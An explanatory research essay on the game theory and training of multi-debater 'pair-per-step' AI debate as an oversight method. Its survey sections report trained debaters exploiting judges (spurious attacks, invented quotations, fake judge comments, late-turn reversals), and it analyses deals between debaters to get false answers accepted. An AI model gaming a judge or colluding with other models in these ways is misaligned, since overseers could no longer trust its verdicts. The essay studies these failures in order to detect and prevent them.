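Even with a judge who scores every statement correctly, debate helps only if training can find good strategies for the debaters. Finding them was the other difficulty Irving and colleagues raised with pair-per-step debate. The theory of games is more complicated with many players, and the most impressive self-play results have come from two-player zero-sum games. The theoretical problem affects pair-per-step debate less than the 2018 paper suggests, but ties and deals between pairs cause other problems.

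### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve

Suppose again that Alice must hide an error in the lower or upper half of a range, and Bob must choose which half to challenge. This time the judge is worse at following arguments about the upper half. If Bob challenges an error there, the judge sides with him only half the time, so Alice's average score in that case is 0.

| | Bob challenges the lower half | Bob challenges the upper half |
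|---|---|---|
| **Alice hides the error in the lower half** | −1 | +1 |
| **Alice hides the error in the upper half** | +1 | 0 |

Let x be the probability that Alice uses the lower half. She averages 1 − 2x if Bob challenges the lower half, and x if he challenges the upper half. The highest average she can guarantee is 1/3, by choosing x = 1/3. Bob can keep her average to 1/3 by challenging the lower half a third of the time.

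This is a small linear program, a problem of finding the best value of something within limits that are all straight lines. A larger table works the same way, with one limit for each thing the opponent might say. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) gives the programs for both players, and computers can solve them in time polynomial in the size of the table. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that two strategies form an equilibrium of such a game exactly when each gives its player the best possible guarantee. Since Bob wants the outcome that is worst for Alice, she can plan for the worst without predicting what he will do.

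This no longer works with a third player, Carol. She may want something other than Alice's defeat, so Alice has to predict what Carol will do. Alice's average score also depends on Bob's probabilities multiplied by Carol's, so the limits are no longer straight lines. Even two-player games are hard to solve when the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared.

### What PPAD is

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) traced the difficulty to a class of problems called PPAD ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs") in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that a particular combinatorial principle guarantees that these problems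 have solutions.

To see the principle, imagine a building with one-way passages between its rooms. Each room has at most one way in and at most one way out. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and have to find another room where a path begins or ends. Such a room must exist. If you follow the passages, you can never return to the starting room, because it has no way in, or to any other room you have visited, because it would need a second way in. The building has a finite number of rooms, so the path must end.

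Finding the end can still take too long. A building can have 2¹⁰⁰ rooms if each room has a 100-bit number and a short program computes which rooms are next to it. A computer that walked through a billion rooms a second might need 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such building.

Finding an equilibrium, or getting close to one, is PPAD-complete for general games, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though the evidence against it is weaker than for the hardest problems in NP.

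This matters for training because self-play is an algorithm. If it reached an equilibrium quickly in every game, it would be the fast general method for computing equilibria that nobody has found. A shorter version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* presents the result as evidence that markets, too, can take prohibitively long to converge to equilibrium. But PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games, and equilibria may be much easier to find in a particular kind of debate.

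### Many-player games that stay easy

A game made up of ten separate two-player zero-sum games can be solved with one linear program for each. Cai, Candogan and colleagues showed in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming still works when the games share players. Each player may take part in several two-player games at once, as long as it uses the same strategy in all of them, its total score is the sum of its scores in each, and all the players' totals add up to zero.

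To prove this, take any set of strategies and let wᵢ be the highest score player i could get by switching while the others keep theirs. Each wᵢ is at least player i's current score, and the current scores sum to zero, so the wᵢ sum to at least zero. If they sum to exactly zero, no player can gain by switching, so the strategies are an equilibrium. A linear program can find strategies that minimize this sum, because each player's score is a sum of two-player terms.

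Simple learning methods also work in these games. The players' average strategies approach an equilibrium if each player adjusts its strategy and, over many rounds, does about as well as its best fixed choice would have done. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that if none of n players could have gained more than ε from a fixed choice, the average strategies are within nε of an equilibrium. With 20 players and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2. This paper and *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) also study games of this kind that last several steps.

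Pair-per-step debate generally isn't one of these games, because the verdict on Alice₀ may depend on everything said afterwards. Whether Bob₂'s objection hurts her can depend on how Alice₃ answers it. If the judge looked only at the two statements made at each step, the verdicts would separate, but then no later debater could refute Alice₀.

### Solving pair-per-step debate from the end

Pair-per-step debate avoids the PPAD problem differently, by having only one pair speak at a time. This argument is not in the 2018 paper, but it follows from working backward from the end of the debate.

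If each pair speaks once, everyone hears all earlier steps, and the two members of a pair speak simultaneously, the analysis can start with the last pair. For any given history, each possible pair of statements completes the transcript, so the judge's verdicts on the last pair form a payoff table. Aliceₙ₋₁'s gain is Bobₙ₋₁'s loss, so a linear program solves the last pair's game.

Now fix what the last pair would do after every history and move back one step. Each pair of statements by Aliceₙ₋₂ and Bobₙ₋₂ leads to a known mixture of endings. Averaging the verdict on their pair over those endings gives another zero-sum table. In general, the entry for statements a and b at step i after history h is

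Vᵢ(h, a, b) = the average of vᵢ(τ) over the ways the later pairs would complete the transcript.

The procedure solves one table for every history and ends at step 0. With two possible statements per debater and five steps, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 tables and 1,024 complete transcripts. The total time is polynomial in the size of this tree. Linear programs with rational numbers have rational solutions, so the procedure avoids the irrational probabilities that can arise in other games with three or more players.

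With 1,000 possible statements per debater at each of ten steps, the tree still contains 10⁶⁰ transcripts. But a two-player debate with 20 statements in total has just as many, and no one would solve either by filling in tables.

Real debaters need a method that doesn't list every possible statement. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies one for two players who repeat a game. Each player has an assistant that finds the best reply to the opponent's past statements after adding random noise to the scores. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the best fixed statement is on the order of √(ln N / T), where N is the number of possible statements. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the shortfall drops to about 0.1 after 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Without the noise, an efficient method can need on the order of √N rounds, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ here. A trained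 language model is only a rough substitute for such an assistant.

Two changes to the rules would bring back PPAD-hardness. The first is to let two pairs speak at the same time, which puts all four players in one simultaneous game. If neither Bob has anything useful to say, as in the silent-partner argument, the two Alices can be playing any two-player game, including the hard ones. The same happens under the second change, where one pair speaks after the other but cannot hear what the first pair said. A designer who wants the easier theory should therefore let one pair speak at a time and make each step public before the next begins.

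### Ties that decide earlier pairs

Working backward from the end of the debate finds an equilibrium, but there may be others with different results. Each table has a single value for the pair that is speaking. That value doesn't determine the scores of earlier pairs, which can depend on how the current pair chooses between equally good statements.

Suppose the debate about the primes up to 20 has two steps. Alice₀ says there are 9, with 4 in 1–10 and 5 in 11–20, and Bob₀ says there are 8. Alice₁ and Bob₁ can each say something true about the lower half, where Alice₀'s count is right, or about the upper half, where it is wrong. The judge considers all these statements equally good, so Alice₁ and Bob₁ each average 0 whatever they do. If nobody mentions the upper half, the judge believes Alice₀ 80% of the time. The table gives Alice₀'s average score.

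| | Bob₁ discusses the lower half | Bob₁ discusses the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice₁ discusses the lower half** | 0.6 | −1 |
| **Alice₁ discusses the upper half** | −1 | −1 |

Every cell is an equilibrium for the last pair. Alice₀ and Bob₀ both do best by saying 8 if that pair habitually discusses the upper half. If it habitually discusses the lower half, they both do best by saying 9, and the debate settles on a false answer.

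Cai and colleagues give a published example of the same effect, in which three players each show heads or tails. Player a can only show heads, and player c chooses heads. Player b wins 1 from a if their sides differ and loses 1 to a if they match. Player b also wins 1 from c if their sides match and loses 1 to c if they differ. Player b's total is therefore zero with either side. In one equilibrium, b shows tails, so a loses 1 and c gains 1. In another, b tosses a coin, so a and c both average zero.

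When players take turns and see everything, ties are the only source of this problem. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, restate the standard result that such a game has just one subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player gets the same score from two different endings. Win-or-lose verdicts break this condition in any debate with more than two endings, because each debater can get only two scores. If the last speaker has 1,000 possible statements, at least 500 of them must earn the same score.

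Graded verdicts would produce fewer ties. The judge could also break ties, for instance by taking 0.05 points from a debater who does not expose an earlier error and giving them to an opponent who does. Alice₁ and Bob₁ would then both discuss the upper half. In theory a bonus of any size is enough, but in training it takes roughly 1,600 pairs to distinguish a difference of 0.05 from the noise of win-or-lose verdicts.

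Ties can also make training unstable. The last pair's reward doesn't determine what it does in a tie, so small changes to the model may change its behavior, and the earlier speakers then have to adapt. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in groups of cooperating language models. With more models, there are more self-consistent ways of working together, and the group may alternate between them or drift from one to another.

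Their remedy is to reward each model for keeping some randomness in its choices. If this reward is strong enough compared with the models' influence on one another, there is only one equilibrium. On six sets of reasoning and planning problems, their fine-tuned version scored 8.5 percentage points higher on average than other fine-tuning methods.

In the primes example, randomness would make Alice₁ and Bob₁ each choose a half by tossing a coin. At least one of them would mention the upper half 75% of the time, and Alice₀ would earn −0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6 by lying. But suppose each of them has eleven equally good statements, only one of which exposes the error. At least one of them would then expose it about 17% of the time, and Alice₀ would earn about +0.32 by lying. Randomness makes the outcome predictable, but whether it favours the truth depends on how many equally good statements don't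 expose the error.

### Deals between members of different pairs

Alice₀ and Bob₀ can't both gain from a deal, because their scores sum to zero. But Alice₀ and Alice₁ can both gain from a deal that lowers the two Bobs' scores, and Alice₀ and Bob₁ can both gain from one that lowers the scores of Bob₀ and Alice₁.

Suppose Alice₀ can word a definition so that it gives Alice₁ an easy win later. This lowers Alice₀'s score in her own pair by 0.1 and raises Alice₁'s score by 0.5. In return, Alice₁ can leave a false total from Alice₀ unchallenged, which lowers Alice₁'s score by 0.1 and raises Alice₀'s by 0.5. Each cell gives Alice₀'s score and then Alice₁'s.

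| | Alice₁ protects Alice₀ | Alice₁ does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice₀ helps Alice₁** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.5 |
| **Alice₀ does not** | 0.5, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

In a single debate the deal fails because Alice₁ speaks last and gains 0.1 by breaking it, so Alice₀ has no reason to help her. If the two meet repeatedly and remember what happened, they can keep the deal going. Alice₁ would gain 0.1 once by breaking it but lose 0.4 in every later debate, so she keeps to it whenever there is at least a 20% chance of another debate. The argument that memory makes no difference in a repeated two-player zero-sum game does not apply here.

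Bob₁ still has a reason to oppose the deal, since he would gain by showing that Alice₁'s argument relies on a misleading definition. If he can do so reliably, the deal is useless. Bob₀ has the strongest reason to expose the false total, but he has already spoken.

Most debate training uses one network for every role, which changes the problem. Suppose one network plays both Alices, a second plays both Bobs, and training sums each network's rewards. The deal then earns the Alice network 0.8 per debate without any memory or trust. Crediting each statement only with its own verdict removes this direct reward.

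If one network plays all four debaters, their rewards always sum to zero, since the Bobs lose the 0.8 that the Alices gain. Because the network plays both sides, it may learn to expose its own tricks when it plays Bob. But the constant total doesn't protect against a network that aims to get a false answer accepted, because four colluding debaters earn the same total as four honest ones. Only the separate updates for each seat discourage the lie, and only if the network tries to win when it plays Bob. Two-player debate with one network has the same weakness.

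A designer can make deals harder by clearing memory between debates, assigning the names Alice and Bob at random at every step, and sometimes bringing in speakers from a different training run. Irving and colleagues suggested using a pool of opponents from earlier in training to prevent cycles, and noted that the first version of AlphaGo used one while later versions worked without it. In pair-per-step debate, a pool would also help because a debater drawn from it would not know the deal.

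### What trained debaters have learned

Experiments with trained debaters have so far mostly used two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argue about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not produce a similar gain. However, the experimenters assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a wrong one.

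In later runs, the debaters chose what to say. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which one Qwen model both proposed solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version with four turns, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first reply and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

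Answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge comes to reject 60% of correct solutions and 90% of incorrect ones. A correct solution still wins 40% of the time and an incorrect one 10%, so the proposer has a good reason to be correct. If the critic improves until the judge rejects 90% of both, the proposer no longer has that reason.

A dishonest critic does less harm in these two-player designs than it would in pair-per-step debate. After training, people use only the proposer's answer, so the critic's statements don't matter in themselves. In pair-per-step debate, each new pair builds on whatever won earlier, so a false objection that wins at step 2 can mislead everyone at step 3.

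Kenton and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they weakened their judge. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said that she had misread the question. Debate still did better than training Alice alone. When she trained without an opponent, about 90% of her solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

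In one of that study's smaller experiments, the judge compared two independent solutions side by side, with no critic. Alice exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A judge faces a similar risk when the members of a pair can't answer each other and nobody refutes them later. Preliminary versions that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which is a reason to be cautious about calling a draw whenever both members of a pair say something true.

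Whether the critic needs training is less clear. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that training both players together is essential. But they also cite a study by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by choosing the best of several replies. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

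The judge may be the main obstacle. Bob learned well when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train him to say whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

A theoretical result also suggests that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict per question. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that take d mistakes to learn when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. With d = 10, each wrong verdict can add roughly ten mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner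 normally sees the correct label after each guess, each wrong label eventually adds about one.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a constant number of mistakes but two opposed debaters can never learn. A debater that tries only to win may never make the statements that would show how the judge thinks. This suggests that some training time should go to varied arguments rather than only to winning ones. It still isn't a reason to reward agreement, because the cooperating debaters in the model aim to find the truth, and no reward guarantees that aim.

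### When honest incentives are not enough

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate, which in theory rewards honest play. They used questions about long passages and began with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger model checked the final claim in each debate. The training penalised Bob, the estimator, when his probabilities were far from the checker's verdicts. It rewarded Alice, the prover, for finding claims Bob had misjudged and for leading to correct answers.

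Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend. Alice's reward stayed mostly negative, and by the usual measure her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Her smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, which made the checker's verdicts noisy. In an example from a 3-billion-parameter version, Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

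Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't automatically find honest behaviour even when debaters have an incentive to be honest, and they consider this failure structural rather than a matter of scale. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Alice hardly changed during training, so the results don't show what a well-trained Alice would do, and the models struggled to break a claim into parts at all. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, had only 120 rounds of training, which took four days. The debates were also short, with no planted flaws. The results are better evidence that debaters need some basic skills before the incentives can work. Guan and Hou recommend first making the checker reliable and training Bob on a fixed set of claims, then training Alice and Bob together.

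### Training three or more roles

Researchers who have trained language models for discussions among several participants have usually based the reward on known answers. *MADA-RL* rewards critics for improving on the first answers. It allows several rounds of revision and counts only the last round's answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to use such discussions well. The model answers each question eight times, then answers again after seeing pairs of these solutions, and gets +1 for a correct solution and −1 otherwise. Neither method has a judge who could be fooled, so neither can show whether adding debaters makes a judge easier or harder to fool.

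Shao and colleagues came closer when they trained a proof-writing model with two levels of critics, but the critics learned from experts' marks and the roles did not have opposed scores. None of these projects trained pairs with their own scores, so no one has yet measured how pair-per-step debate affects a model's honesty.

Training more roles in one network also has drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues used half of each batch to train Bob, and the two roles may have interfered with each other. They also cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. Separate networks would avoid any interference between roles but double the memory, and twenty separate debaters would need twenty times the memory of a single network.

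One of their techniques would suit pair-per-step debate well. They stopped each debate at a random turn, generated several alternative replies from that point, and compared the rewards. With own scores, this method would compare several versions of Alice₂'s statement after the same history and score each only by the verdict on her pair.

### A test at equal cost

The studies so far do not compare the different ways of adding debaters, so the following test is a proposal. It uses one language model for all debaters, one weaker judge that stays fixed, and questions with known answers, which the experimenters use only for marking. Every debate has ten steps and twenty statements of 100 words. There are four arrangements:

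- **Two-player debate.** One Alice and one Bob speak at every step, keep their private notes, and receive one verdict.
- **Pairs with shared scores.** A new Alice and Bob speak at each step without earlier speakers' notes. One verdict covers each side.
- **Pairs with own scores.** New speakers take over in the same way, but the judge gives ten verdicts, and each verdict affects only its own pair.
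- **Teams with cross-examination.** Alice and Bob debate as usual, and each may cross-examine copies of the other.

If one network plays every debater, debate between pairs with shared scores differs from two-player debate only in the debaters' private notes. Comparing the two shows how much a debater's memory matters. Comparing pairs that share scores with pairs whose members are scored individually then isolates the effect of the rewards.

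Suppose the judge reads 2,000 words and writes 100 for each verdict, and cross-examination adds three questions with ten short answers each, or about 1,000 words. If each arrangement has a budget of 2 million words of debate and 2.1 million words of judging, the arrangements will run different numbers of debates.

| Arrangement | Words by debaters | Words read or written by the judge | Debates within budget |
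|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player debate | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs with shared scores | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs with own scores | 2,000 | 3,000 | 700 |
| Teams with cross-examination | 3,000 | 2,100 | about 670 |

A real experiment would count computing operations, because a copy also has to read the earlier transcript. It would need far more debates and several training runs of each arrangement to separate real differences from luck.

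The test should also include some simpler methods. One trains Alice with the judge and no opponent, and another uses a fixed critic. A third uses the whole budget on one model that answers many times, and the judge picks the best answer. Xie and colleagues note that groups of models often fail to beat this third method reliably.

The main measure is the accuracy of the opening answer, since people would normally use the trained model without a debate. Accuracy should be measured at the end of training rather than at its peak, because nobody could identify the peak without already knowing the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found a gain in peak accuracy of about 2 percentage points. Detecting a gain that small when accuracy is near 75% requires about 3,750 test questions per arrangement, or fewer if all four arrangements are tested on the same questions.

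**Conceding a planted error.** Experimenters replace one of Alice's early statements in a debate with a false one, let the debate continue, and count how often the next Alice corrects it. In other debates, they insert a true statement and have Bob object to it. A model that concedes 70% of the false statements and 65% of the true ones has learned to give in to objections rather than to recognise errors. The test works only if the debaters' instructions allow concessions. Carro and colleagues' debaters could not be tested this way because they were told never to abandon the statement they were defending.

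To measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts at each step, the judge scores every pair in all four arrangements after training, including those where these verdicts did not affect the rewards. Experts or a program label the same statements true or false. The results should show separately how often the judge rejects true statements and how often it accepts false ones, because a critic's spurious attacks raise the first rate and may lower the second.

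**Adding one debater.** Carol joins for one statement, and everyone's word limit drops from 100 to 95 to keep the debate the same length. When debaters are in teams or share scores, she joins Alice's side in half the debates and Bob's in the other half. When each debater has their own score, she joins one of the pairs, and the winner of that step gets 1 while the other two get −½ each. That step now has three players, so the linear program no longer solves it. The experimenters should also train with two extra debaters, because in Sornwanee's model an odd number of debaters can behave quite differently from an even number.

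### What each failure would look like

Each arrangement has a characteristic way to fail.

| Arrangement | Likely failure | What the test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player debate | Alice defends her mistakes | She rarely concedes a planted error, even after Bob has explained it |
| Pairs with shared scores | A team stays with a poor plan | When the experimenters insert an honest opening, later teammates still lie and the team's score falls |
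| Pairs with own scores | Nobody follows up an error | Most single verdicts are right, but planted errors go unmentioned and final answers are often wrong |
| Teams with cross-examination | Copies repeat the same error | Their answers agree, and the planted error survives the questioning |

The signs that debaters are learning to exploit the judge are the same in every arrangement. Alice's reward rises while her answers get worse, or the judge rejects more true statements as Bob improves. A steady win rate doesn't rule out exploitation, because both players can change at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for progress by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice showed no clear improvement after about 40% of training, and Bob showed none after about 25%.

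Swapping debaters between training runs can also distinguish ties from deals. Suppose the experimenters keep the first pair from one run and replace all the later pairs with pairs from another. If Alice₀'s win rate with a false answer falls from 80% to 30% but the later speakers score as well as before, ties were probably deciding her result. If she and one of the later speakers both score well together but badly with debaters from other runs, they probably had a deal. The transcripts may then show what each was doing for the other.

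Adding a third debater, Carol, can lower accuracy for two reasons, which a test with a fourth debater can help distinguish. If accuracy falls with three debaters and recovers with four, the number of debaters is affecting who wins, regardless of what they say. If accuracy falls with three and falls further with four, the extra debaters are probably taking up words or the judge's attention that the original two needed. Repeating the test with the full 100 words for each debater would show whether the problem is words or attention, though the debate would cost slightly more.
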